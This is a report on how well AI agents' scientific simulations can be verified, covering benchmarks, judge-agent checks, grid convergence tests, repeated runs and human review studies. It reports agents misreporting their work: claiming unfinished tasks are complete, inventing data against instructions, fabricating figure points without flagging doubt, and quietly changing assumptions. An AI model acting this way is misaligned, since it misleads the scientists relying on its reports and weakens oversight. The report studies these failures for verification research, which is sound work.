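*OSWorld-Science* tested 12 newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 146 tasks with scientific software, some involving physical simulators. The agents worked from screenshots, clicking and typing commands. Each model attempted each task once. *OSWorld-Science* classifies what the agent had produced by the end of 1,530 of these runs. The table shows five of the nine software groups and the total for all nine.

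| Software | Fully correct | Wrong or partly wrong | No answer, or only a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSYS (engineering simulation) | 66 | 5 | 91 |
| OpenFOAM (flow simulation) | 77 | 17 | 66 |
| CIAO and DS9 (X-ray astronomy) | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| SAS and R (statistics) | 144 | 62 | 13 |
| Chemistry software | 28 | 174 | 299 |
| All nine groups | 402 | 400 | 667 |

Most failures were obvious because there was no answer to review. Of the 667 runs in the last column, 613 had run out of steps or time, and only 47 had stopped on their own. So when an agent reports that it has finished, it has usually left a file. But about half of all properly formatted answers were wrong or partly wrong. The share was 13% for the two simulators, where a reviewer who only checked that a result existed would still have accepted 22 bad ones.

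One astronomy task required agents to count the X-ray photons from a distant galaxy within a circle 5 arcseconds in radius and subtract the background. MiniMax M3 left out the symbol for arcseconds, so the software used a radius of 5 pixels. The software reported an area of 80 pixels, about a quarter of the correct 326, but the agent still described the radius as 5 arcseconds. It submitted a count of 1,394.34, about 2% below the correct 1,424.92. The error was small because the galaxy's light is concentrated near the centre.

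On the same task, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra both saw a results window in which the final value had scrolled out of view. Astra opened the output file and read the value there. Terra calculated a value from two visible numbers, subtracting the uncertainty of 16.28 from the count of 1,427 photons. It should have subtracted the background of about 2. When Terra later reopened its own spreadsheet, it compared the number with itself and wrote that the file "already contains the correct background-subtracted value".

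Agents in the benchmark's map tasks checked their work, but mostly to confirm that the output existed and had the expected structure. In seven runs that required tracing every building in an aerial image, the agent reported completion with buildings missing. No agent checked for missing buildings in the eight runs that delivered outlines.

Checking values helps only if the check can reveal the error. When aligning two satellite images, Claude Fable 5.1 reported an average error of 2.8 pixels. It had measured this at the same four points it used for the alignment, where a close fit is expected. At 104 other points, the error was 216 pixels.

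The benchmark stores every screenshot and action, so its records can reveal both these failures to check and misreporting. In a task with Praat, a program for analysing speech, MiniMax M3 clicked on the wrong icon and opened a text editor. The editor stayed on screen for at least 27 steps while the agent described labelling a recording in Praat and saving the file. The agent then reported the task as complete, although no file existed. The records don't show whether the model misread the screenshots or ignored them.

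In *PRBench*, some agents invented output data although the instructions explicitly forbade it. The best agent averaged 92% for following instructions and delivering the requested files, but 21% for the accuracy of the data. Agents can also invent data when no simulation has failed. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an agent made up part of a digitised figure without expressing doubt.

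### Explanations as evidence

Agents can reach a result that looks right and explain it with physics that their own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this with Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. Agents simulated a light detector buried in ice and looked for a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light arrives. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 20 of the 28 attempts, and two other models ran the rest. In seven attempts, the result held under the conditions the agent had presented, but the agent's explanation either contradicted its data or went beyond what the data supported.

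Three agents measured how much of the light arrived in the first 20 to 25% of each event's duration. With the detector 10 metres away, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated the two well. All three agents wrongly explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. In their own simulations, only 17% of the light from electrons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 37% for muons.

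The measure had worked for a different reason. Electrons produce far more light, including a few late arrivals that lengthen the event, so more of the remaining light falls in the event's first quarter. At 25 metres both shares were 51%, which the explanation gave no reason to expect.

An agent can also reject a user's false claim without checking its own reasoning. Eulig gave five agents a false statement about the early light, and all five rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then defended its preferred measure by saying that the muons' light had a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds.

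Some agents knew the correct physics but did not use it. Two explained, without any hint, why muons also produce late light, which implies that a very short time window at the start would work best. However, one chose a wide window and the other a different method. Such cases suggest that ignorance did not cause these choices. Eulig could identify them because he had both the agents' reasoning and the simulated data.

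How much an agent explains its actions also does not indicate whether it succeeded. In *OSWorld-Science*, the GPT models commented on their actions in fewer than 5% of replies and Qwen-CUA in 91%. Among runs of the same model in the same field, successful runs did not contain noticeably more or less commentary than failed ones.

In *Solver to System* (2026), two Gemini models that judged whether simulation code was physically valid sometimes rejected faulty code for the wrong reasons. Running the code made their verdicts more accurate, by 9.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning and by 1.9 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was already right 93% of the time with a high reasoning setting. A reviewer can treat a rejection as a reason to investigate, but should confirm the cause before approving a repair.

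*AutoMOOSE* (2026) uses separate agents to judge whether a run executed and whether its result should be believed. An explanation can help in deciding whether to believe a result if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, more of their light should arrive in the first nanosecond, and the agent's data can show whether it does. In the graphene model, the equivalent test is to calculate the growth time before looking at the simulated one.

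Eulig proposes repeating the agent's analysis under conditions that the claim covers but the agent never tested, such as a greater distance, to catch claims that are too general. A second test recalculates the result with a measure already known to work, but such a measure is rarely available in new research. Together the tests flagged all seven faulty explanations, although Eulig tried them only on the attempts in this study.

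## Mathematical checks and repeated runs as ways to find silent errors

Calculating the expected growth time would have exposed the error in Claude's graphene model, but someone has to think of such a test for each new problem. Two more general methods work without a known answer. Standard tests from numerical mathematics can show whether a program has solved its equations accurately, and giving an agent the same task many times shows how much its results vary.

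In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, published in March 2026, Chengshuai Yang automates the mathematical tests. A planning agent turns the user's request into a specification that lists the region, equations, boundary conditions, starting state, outputs and tolerance. Another agent writes and runs its own solver, so the system does not need input files for existing simulators. The "Judge" applies fixed rules to check the specification before the run and the solution afterwards, and it can send the work back up to three times. Yang describes no document search or image analysis, and identifies the language model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.

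### What the Judge tests

A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the input cause only small changes in that solution. The steel bracket problem is not well-posed when a hinge replaces the fixed end. In Yang's tests, the Judge rejected a heat problem with no starting temperature, since each starting temperature leads to a different result.

The Judge also checks whether the numerical method suits the equations. When methane burns, the fastest reactions are about ten billion times faster than the slowest. A simple time-stepping method needs steps short enough for the fastest reactions throughout the simulation, or its errors grow. The Judge rejects such a method, and the system chooses one designed for this range of speeds.

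Finally, the Judge looks for an error bound, a limit that the error cannot exceed. Yang adds up the contributions of all the steps in the calculation:

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + …

Here ε is the numerical error of a step and L is the largest factor by which later steps can amplify it. A step with an error of 0.1% and an amplification factor of 5 contributes at most 0.5% to the final error. The bound holds only if the specification is correct.

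### A refinement example

To bound or estimate a step's error, an agent needs to know how quickly that error shrinks on a finer grid. For many methods, the error is roughly Ch^p, where h is the grid spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. With p = 2, halving the spacing divides the error by about four.

The NPARC Alliance tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, on NASA's website, works through a simulation of air entering an inlet. The simulation calculates the pressure recovery, the share of the air's total pressure that the inlet preserves.

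| Grid | Relative spacing | Pressure recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 0.96178 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.96854 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.97050 |

The result changes by 0.00676 from the coarse to the medium grid and by 0.00196 from the medium to the fine grid. The ratio of these changes, 3.45, should equal 2^p, where p is the order of convergence. The observed order is therefore 1.79, compared with the method's theoretical order of 2.

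If each further halving divides the change by 3.45, the remaining changes add up to 0.00196/(3.45 − 1), or 0.00080. This is the Richardson estimate of the fine grid's error. Adding it to the fine-grid result gives an estimate of 0.97130 for an infinitely fine grid.

Engineers often report the grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective*. It is the estimated error multiplied by a safety factor of 1.25 and expressed as a percentage of the result. Here the index is 0.10%.

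All three runs must finish before anyone compares them. Code can test whether a solution has stopped changing, whereas the vision model in AI CFD Scientist missed two of four unfinished runs.

Real results are often less regular than the tutorial's. *SIREN* (2026), which presents a program for calculating ship waves, reports wave resistance at eight speeds on three grids. At three speeds, the grid convergence index was well defined and between 0.3 and 8%. At two others, the results did not move steadily in one direction as the grid was refined. At the remaining three, the observed order of convergence was too low or negative for a meaningful Richardson estimate. An automated check has to recognise these cases and report that no estimate is available.

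Even results that converge steadily can give an error band that misses the true value. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) simulated an electrode used to treat heart tissue and determined its impedance (electrical resistance) very precisely as 93.9503 ohms. On meshes without extra refinement at the electrode's corners, the usual index gave a band from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms. The band misses by only 0.0004 ohms, but this shows that the index is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

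### A converged answer to the wrong question

Suppose an agent simulates the steel bracket twice, each time on three grids. In one simulation the bar lies flat, as the drawing shows, and in the other its sides are swapped. The illustrative numbers below are peak stresses in MPa, with the same relative error in both simulations.

| Bar | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Richardson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
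| Lying flat | 190.00 | 197.50 | 199.38 | 200.0 |
| Standing on its edge | 63.33 | 65.83 | 66.46 | 66.7 |

Both simulations have an observed order of 2 and a grid convergence index of about 0.4%. The grid convergence test shows that 66.7 MPa is an accurate stress for a bar on its edge, but the user asked about a bar lying flat.

Dovelos tested this with real code by putting five one-line errors into a correct solver that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. The correct impedance is 93.95 ohms.

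| Error | Reported impedance (ohms) |
|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 |
| Factor for the distance from the axis missing | 0.393 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |

All five versions converged. An order-of-magnitude check would catch only the value of 0.393, and even an experienced engineer would probably accept 94.16. A program written by Qwen 3.8 also converged, although it never solved the equation and left every point inside the region at 0 volts.

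The method of manufactured solutions can test the code itself. The tester chooses a solution, works out which source term would produce it, and checks that the program returns that solution when given the source term. This would have caught Qwen's error. However, *spectroxide* (2026) notes of its own program for studying the early universe that the method tests whether the code solves its equations correctly, not whether those equations are physically correct.

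Another check inserts the computed solution into the equation and measures the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. *AutoNumerics* (2026), an agent system that writes solvers, does this when no exact solution is available. But the generated solver computes its own residual, so if it uses the same wrong equation to find the solution and to check it, the residual will be small. Conservation checks have a similar weakness. The simulation with the wrong CO₂ injection rate, for example, passed the mass-balance test.

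Dovelos instead uses a separate checker that reads a written specification of the physics. The checker first tests whether the voltages on the boundaries match the specification exactly. It then calculates a lower and an upper limit on the true impedance. Any voltage field with the right boundary values gives a lower limit, and any current that conserves charge gives an upper one, even if neither field solves the equation. If the solver reports an impedance outside these limits, that value is wrong.

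The checker caught all five errors. It detected the one that changed the impedance by only 0.2% because the voltage at the top boundary should have been zero but was not. It also found that Qwen's solution did not support the reported impedance. These limits are stronger evidence than a convergence test, but Dovelos demonstrated them only on one linear, steady problem. Like Song and colleagues' check for MOOSE decks, the checker depends on a correct specification.

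### From 56 silent failures to two

Yang counts a silent failure when the system returns, without a warning, an answer that misses the expert's result by more than the tolerance for that field. Without the Judge, this happened in 56 of 134 cases (42%). The checks before the run reduced the number to 8, and the checks on the solution reduced it to 2 (1.5%).

Of the 134 cases, Yang had used 12 to design the checks and had built 50 to be ambiguous or mathematically difficult. The other 72 came from 12 outside scientists, who each submitted six problems from their own research. An independent coordinator collected these problems before the system attempted any, and Yang had fixed the criteria for success in advance. These 72 tasks are the best evidence of how the system would do in real work.

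| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved without the Judge | Solved with the Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Standard research problems | 30 | 17 | 27 |
| Frontier research problems | 24 | 7 | 19 |
| All | 72 | 38 (53%) | 64 (89%) |

Most of this large improvement seems to come from the well-posedness check, since removing that check alone lowered the number of solved tasks from 64 to 50. The scientists had already solved the problems with their own tools, so they could grade the answers competently. But this also means that an expert could specify and solve every problem, which may not be true of a new design or an unfinished research question.

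The reduction in silent failures is less certain than the increase in solved tasks. The paper describes all 34 tasks that failed without the Judge as wrong answers. Of the eight tasks that failed with the Judge, only one had a wrong answer, while the Judge rejected five and two ran out of memory. If some of the 34 also ran out of memory or crashed, those failures were not silent, and the 42% figure is too high.

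Some calculations were correct but used an inadequate model. A chemical engineer who asked for a simulation of a packed-bed reactor judged the answer only partly correct, because the system had used a general formula for one part of the process instead of simulating it in detail. The answer still came with an error bound. In a simulation of COVID-19 in eight US counties, the equations were well-posed and the solver was suitable, but the system missed the timing of the peak by 12.4% on average because the model couldn't represent when public-health measures started. Finding such errors requires validating the model against data.

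### The straight ruler

Yang reports that both remaining failures occurred near a bifurcation, a point where the solution splits into several branches. For example, a thin ruler pressed from both ends bows to one side above a certain force. The equations still have a solution in which the ruler stays straight, and a program can calculate it accurately, but the slightest disturbance would make a real ruler bend. The system missed this kind of buckling in one failure and chose the wrong branch of a fluid flow in the other.

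The error bound does not help here because the amplification factor L grows without limit near the bifurcation. Yang proposes changing the parameters by 5%, or slightly disturbing the starting conditions, and flagging large differences in the result, but has not yet tested either. For the ruler, the disturbance would have to push sideways, because changing the force by 5% could still produce a straight ruler.

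The count of two failures is also doubtful, because the paper's list of the 50 difficult cases includes a third failure that the checks missed. Counting it would raise the overall rate to 2.2%.

### Who judges the Judge

The Judge's fixed rules aren't subject to the language model's tendencies, but they rely on a specification that the model wrote. In 20 tests with vague or contradictory requests, the planning agent wrote incorrect equations four times. According to one passage, the Judge caught all four by detecting inconsistent units or physically impossible values, but another passage gives its detection rate as 75%. Neither check would catch the swapped bracket, because its units are consistent and its width and height are normal.

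A written specification also does not ensure that the code follows it or that the specification itself matches the request. Song and colleagues found that even when GPT-6 Sol first wrote down the specification it intended to implement, its simulation inputs still often described the wrong problem. Someone who knows what the user wants should therefore read the specification before the Judge uses it.

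Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. The independent coordinator and the outside scientists reduce the problem. Three other researchers also repeated the 12 development problems successfully, but Yang had used those problems to design the checks, so a replication on the 72 outside tasks would be more convincing.

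### Paimon: the same request, many times

Mathematical checks examine one solution at a time. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one correct result is weak evidence of what the agent will do next time.

Paimon is an agent system for simulating moving atoms. It retrieves software documentation, writes and runs simulation scripts, and analyses the results, but does not read images. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, tested it with hundreds of repeated requests. Besides silent and loud errors, they recognise benign ones, which do not invalidate the result. All three can occur in their time-step example, where the user requests 2 femtoseconds:

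| Time step used | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | Benign | The simulation takes longer but is still valid |
| 3 femtoseconds | Silent | The simulation finishes with incorrect thermodynamics |
| 10 femtoseconds | Loud | The simulation crashes |

The limit is so tight because bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate quickly. A bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds, so a step of 3 femtoseconds gives fewer than four positions per vibration. This distorts the motion, and therefore quantities such as temperature and pressure, but doesn't necessarily make the atoms fly apart. In one stage of its workflow, Paimon gives hydrogen the mass of tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen, which slows the vibrations enough to make a step of 2 femtoseconds safe.

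In a refinement test, someone repeats the simulation with a shorter time step and compares the average temperature and energy between the two runs. The test should reveal whether the original step was too long, even if no one reads the script.

The main test was to calculate how quickly lithium ions move through a liquid battery electrolyte. A full simulation takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, so the researchers divided the work into five stages and checked the agent's work at each one. If the work passed, they gave the agent a precomputed result to continue with. In 300 runs per setup, the basic system completed all five stages correctly 29.7% of the time. The rate was 74.7% for a system that added reviewing agents, records of earlier successful runs and structured files for passing data between agents. That system reached 90.0% in 100 runs that let the models, mostly GPT-5, reason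 for longer.

Success in 74.7% of runs corresponds to an average of 94.3% per stage, and success in 90.0% to 97.9%.

Park and colleagues also ran 30 full simulations, of which 22 had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors. A single agent with the same tools and instructions made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs, although they caution that they had not optimised it. Four silent errors in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 30%.

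Some of the variation came from one instruction, which was to extend the simulation if the lithium data did not fit a straight line well enough. The agent did so in three runs, reported the unfinished result with a warning in three others, and reported it without a warning in one. The user had asked for a "quick" simulation, which may have influenced the agent. Seeing only one of these runs would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the agent handles poor data.

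### An error in 99 of 100 scripts

In a separate test, Park and colleagues had the agent write 100 scripts that measure how far lithium ions move. When the agent had only a basic documentation search, 99 of the scripts misused the "com" (centre of mass) option. The agent used it to remove any drift of the whole liquid, but it subtracted the average motion of the selected lithium ions, which is part of what the simulation was supposed to measure.

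Comparing these scripts with each other would not have revealed the error. If an agent makes the same error in 99% of runs, two runs will disagree about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), the same rate as if it made the error in 1% of runs. The rate of agreement therefore does not show whether the agent is almost always right or almost always wrong.

A majority vote can even increase the error rate. If errors are independent and lead to the same wrong answer, a vote among three runs would be wrong about 5% of the time when each run has a 13% error rate, close to that of Paimon's full simulations, but 99.97% of the time when each run has a 99% error rate.

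Better information did correct the "com" error in most scripts. When Park and colleagues had a stronger model mark the relevant parts of the documentation and add guidance before the agent wrote the script, the share of correct scripts rose from 1% to 66%. In a test on heat conduction, the same help raised the share from 42% to 72%, and agents that checked the scripts against the documentation raised it to 95%. These agents found that many scripts lacked the required "virial" option.

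Running the same agent again mainly reveals errors it makes only some of the time. Repetition is more useful if something relevant changes between runs. A different language model might not misinterpret the same option, and a different method of calculating the ions' movement would not use that option at all.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs cannot rule out with 95% one-sided confidence:

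p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of almost 14%. (The interval for the 20 accepted GEOS simulations extends to 16.1% because it is two-sided.) Showing that Paimon fails in less than 5% of its full lithium simulations would take at least 59 runs and about 700 hours on a graphics processor. The result would apply only to that task, prompt and version of the language model.

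A common random error takes fewer runs to discover than a rare one. If an agent makes an error in 10% of its runs, the error has an 88% chance of occurring at least once in 20 runs.

These calculations assume that someone can tell which runs have failed. Park and colleagues could tell because they knew the correct procedure and had written criteria for it. A language model checked the scripts against these criteria, and its verdicts matched the human experts' on all 50 scripts that both graded. A user with a new problem may have no such criteria. If the user notices only half of the silent errors, the true failure rate could still be 28% after 20 runs that appear clean. A user who didn't know what "com" does could have accepted all 100 lithium scripts.

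## People as reviewers: tritium transport and debris-flow simulations

Users who have no written criteria for a correct simulation must rely on their own review of the agent's work. In one study from May 2026, researchers reviewed equations, data and code after an agent had written them. In another from the same month, users inspected a picture of the geometry before the simulator started.

### An omitted term and invented data

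Fusion power plants would burn tritium, a scarce, radioactive form of hydrogen that seeps into the surrounding materials. TMAP8, an open-source program from Idaho National Laboratory, simulates how tritium moves through those materials. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, researchers at the laboratory had agents write two validation cases, which are simulations that reproduce a published experiment and then serve as permanent tests of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the first case and GPT-5.4 on the second. The agents read papers that the researchers had chosen, and they helped set up and run the simulations. One agent also tried to digitise a figure. These are two demonstrations, so they give no error rates.

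The first case models lithium titanate, a ceramic that produces tritium when neutrons hit it. The neutrons also damage the ceramic, and the defects trap tritium. As the ceramic heats up, some defects heal and release what they held. The concentration of trapped tritium, C, therefore changes as

dC/dt = (newly trapped tritium) − αC − kC

where α is the rate at which tritium escapes from intact traps and k is the rate at which traps heal. The agent left out the last term. It had copied a gap in the source paper, which the researchers describe in one place as an ambiguity and in another as an omission.

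As a result, the model overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly when defects healed. Automated checks alone had missed the error, which the researchers found through extensive testing and "adversarial" human review, in which the reviewer looks for faults. The researchers don't report which test or reader noticed it first. Someone who knows the physics can see the problem without the source paper, because a healed trap can no longer hold an atom.

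Comparing the simulation with the experiment would have been a weak test of this term. With the published parameter values, about 1.1% of the trapped tritium escapes from intact traps every second at 700 K, while healing releases only about 0.003%. Leaving out that contribution would barely change the simulated release. The researchers also tuned eight parameters to fit the experiment, which reduced the model's error from 23.1% to 9.2%. The tuned values make healing at 700 K even slower. A good fit to the experiment is therefore little evidence that the equation is complete.

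The second case concerns deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The researchers knew of no published model for this experiment, so the measured curves were the main reference. When asked to read these curves off a figure, the agent captured some complex trends but left out some points and made up others. It did not flag any uncertainty about the result, and the researchers eventually digitised the figure by hand.

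The researchers don't describe how they noticed the invented points. Plotting the extracted points over the original figure would probably have revealed them. The program's tests could not have caught them, because those tests compared the simulation with the extracted points. If the invented points had stayed, the researchers would have tuned the model to fit them.

### What the project history recorded

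The agents worked under project rules in a file called AGENTS.md. Before starting, an agent had to ask for the number of an "issue", an entry that explains the purpose of a change. Each commit (a saved set of changes) had to state how AI had contributed, and the full session logs went into the project's records. The second case took about 70 commits, which a reviewer can use to follow how the model developed. For example, the agent first recommended treating the oxide as a separate region, and the developer then switched to a simpler, continuous description.

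The researchers do not report that anyone found either error by reading this history. The logs are slow to read, and the AI-written summaries shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so a reviewer who relies on the summaries may miss the decision that caused the error.

In long sessions, the agents overlooked some of the written rules. The researchers recommend enforcing the essential ones with small programs that run before every commit. Such a program can add the session log automatically.

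An experienced contributor had previously needed four to five days for a comparable case. A developer who knew less about the physical model took about six hours with an agent. The comparison was not controlled, and the paper does not report review time separately, but it warns that faster writing leaves more for people to review.

TMAP8 follows NQA-1, the engineering society ASME's quality standard for nuclear facilities, although fusion software does not have to. According to the researchers, NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the software. The laboratory's quality plan calls for an independent human reviewer, and the researchers conclude that no agent can fill this role. They treat the person directing the agent as the author, so that person cannot also be the reviewer.

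These rules require a second person to check the work, but they don't require that person to consult another source of information. A reviewer who compared the tritium equation only with the original paper could have met the requirement and still approved the omission. The engineer's signature that Wilke asks for has the same limit unless the engineer also measures the bracket.

### Correcting geometry before the run

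Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the review to an earlier stage in *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation*. Their agent runs on GPT-5.4 and simulates debris flows, fast-moving mixtures of water, mud and rock. It uses DualSPHysics, a simulator that represents the material as moving particles instead of dividing space into a mesh. The agent can read sketches and has notes drawn from the simulator's documentation.

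The agent writes the input file, a program places the particles, and the user sees a picture of their arrangement. The user can ask for changes or edit the file directly. The simulation starts only after the user approves the setup. The AutoSAM paper describes no such approval step for its intermediate file.

Zhang and colleagues tested five cases, with three runs for each type of input. In the text-only runs, the user described the geometry in words. In the others, a sketch showed the geometry and the text gave only the physical settings. The user made one correction per round, and a run failed if the geometry was still wrong after five rounds.

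| Case | Text only: right at once | Text only: average rounds | Sketch: right at once | Sketch: average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of debris collapses (2D) | 0 of 3 | 1.33 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Debris hits a fixed barrier (3D) | 0 of 3 | 1.33 | 0 of 3 | 1.33 |
| Debris leaves a sloping trench (3D) | 0 of 3 | Failed after 5 | 0 of 3 | Failed after 5 |
| Debris slides onto another layer (2D) | 0 of 3 | Failed after 5 | 0 of 3 | Failed after 5 |
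| Same case with a cleaner drawing | – | – | 0 of 3 | 4 |
| Debris hits six movable blocks (3D) | 0 of 3 | 1.67 | 0 of 3 | 2.33 |

Only 2 of the 33 first attempts were right, so the review was essential. Sketches reduced the number of correction rounds only in the simplest case. With the movable blocks, they added rounds because the agent mistook a side view of the barrier for the front view.

The researchers nevertheless favour sketches, partly because the first attempts contained fewer kinds of error. Their classifications add up to 38 errors with text alone and 22 with sketches, not counting the cleaner drawing. But in two of the trench runs with sketches, the simulator's setup program could not read the input file, so there was no geometry to check for further errors. Without the trench case, the totals are 24 and 17. A fairer test would also include a sketch with the dimensions repeated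 in the text, which Zhang and colleagues suggest but did not try.

One frequent error was a wall only one layer of particles thick, which can let debris leak through or produce the wrong forces near it. The agent's notes specify a minimum thickness, but a hand-drawn wall is usually just a line. The cleaner drawing showed the wall's thickness, and all three runs that used it reached an acceptable geometry.

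Both failed cases involve a slope. The agent had to define the debris along the slope and then rotate it into position, and it usually got this wrong. It handled the slope correctly once the user mentioned "local coordinates", but by then there were too many other errors to fix within five rounds.

The picture users approve does not show the debris's density or viscosity, so a reviewer also needs a list of those values. The study counted how many corrections the agent needed, but did not test whether users would approve planted errors.

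### Questions about the results

Users also reviewed the analysis after each simulation. In 57 attempts at 19 tasks, the agent was right the first time in 35. In 6 more it corrected itself without new technical information, and in the remaining 16 the user had to supply knowledge that the agent lacked.

In one of these, the user asked how much debris was leaving the trench per second. The agent reported a peak of 1.08 billion kilograms per second and noted that this looked unusually large, but it could not find the cause. After the user supplied the mass of each particle and the position of the outlet, the agent got a result of zero, which it attributed to corrupted coordinates in the data file. The user then looked at the file and saw that the agent had shifted the columns by one, so it was treating each particle's identification number as its height. Correcting this gave a peak of 4.36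 kilograms per second.

The first answer was wrong by a factor of about 250 million, so anyone would have questioned it. Another error was harder to notice. When the user asked how much debris had passed a barrier, the agent answered that 0.56% had gone over the top and 3.45% had leaked around the sides. The user then asked how it had told the two apart. The agent had looked only at where the particles ended up, so it had counted as leakage the debris that went over the barrier and then fell.

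The agent then followed each particle's path and reported that 1.49% went over the top and 2.52% went around the sides. Zhang and colleagues consider this more accurate. But the agent had also lowered its assumed height for the top of the barrier from 11 to 6 metres without pointing this out, which may explain some of the difference between its two answers. The agent listed both heights, so comparing the assumptions behind the answers would have revealed the change.

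### How well people find errors

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often engineers catch errors in an agent's simulations. The closest evidence comes from people who reviewed agents' work on websites, code and spreadsheets.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 technology workers each. In the first, participants used a web agent to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

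In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although each type of summary was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A simulation log could easily give reviewers the same impression.

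The third study compared the agent's ordinary log with an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Linked requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
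| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The second and third rows follow from the published accuracy figures.)

The new interface did not help participants catch more wrong answers, and those who missed one were more confident. The study is small, so the exact differences are uncertain. A likely reason for the added confidence is that the interface showed a green check mark wherever the agent's log listed a requirement as met, even if it was not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also observed that people often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere.

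Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *From Watching to Steering*, a study of coding agents. They gave 20 people excerpts from ten agent sessions, either as raw logs or as a structured diagram. With the diagram, participants answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs. But the questions were multiple-choice and covered what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, whereas a reviewer in practice doesn't know whether there is an error to find. The results are consistent if a better display mainly helps people locate a problem they already suspect.

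In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people found an average of 2.12 issues per session when they could inspect and redirect the agent's steps, compared with 1.75 when they could not. Their task success rates were similar, at 53% with this option and 50% without it.

These studies asked people to pay attention to the agent's work, so they may overstate how well people review in everyday use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that 17 developers interviewed described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. Correcting a simulation can mean hours of recomputing, which is another reason to check the input before the run.

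Engineers may be better reviewers than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no over-reliance on AI in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Over-reliance was stronger among paid online participants with no stake in the answer. But knowing the subject does not help a reviewer who never sees the wrong value or has nothing to compare it with.

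### What a useful record contains

A provenance record can make that comparison easier by showing where each number came from. Laboratories often lose this information even when no agent is involved. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, traced 26 values that people had typed into a materials laboratory's records. The original files were usually still attached to the right sample, but nothing linked a number to its file. Thirteen values matched what the laboratory's software read from the files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. The records also contained an obvious error, a coating thickness of 319.4 metres.

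For each extracted value, the redesigned notebook stores the source file, the program that read it and that program's version. For each calculated value, it stores the formula and the inputs. A check can then repeat the extraction or calculation and flag any number that has changed.

Some values also depend on a choice that is not in the file. To measure a coating's thickness, someone marks one area on the coating and one on the bare surface next to it. In one test, different areas gave anything from 230 to 770 nanometres, so the notebook also records the chosen areas. Penkov and Shen had agents enter 46 values this way, and all passed the repeat check. Passing shows that a value follows from the recorded choices, but those choices can still be poor.

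Other systems record the agent's actions. PROV-AGENT (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) builds on W3C PROV, a general standard for linking data to the processes and people or programs behind it. PROV-AGENT adds the prompts, the model's responses, the model's name and settings, and the inputs and outputs of every tool call. It links these records so that a user can trace a result back to its source or find everything that a faulty decision affected.

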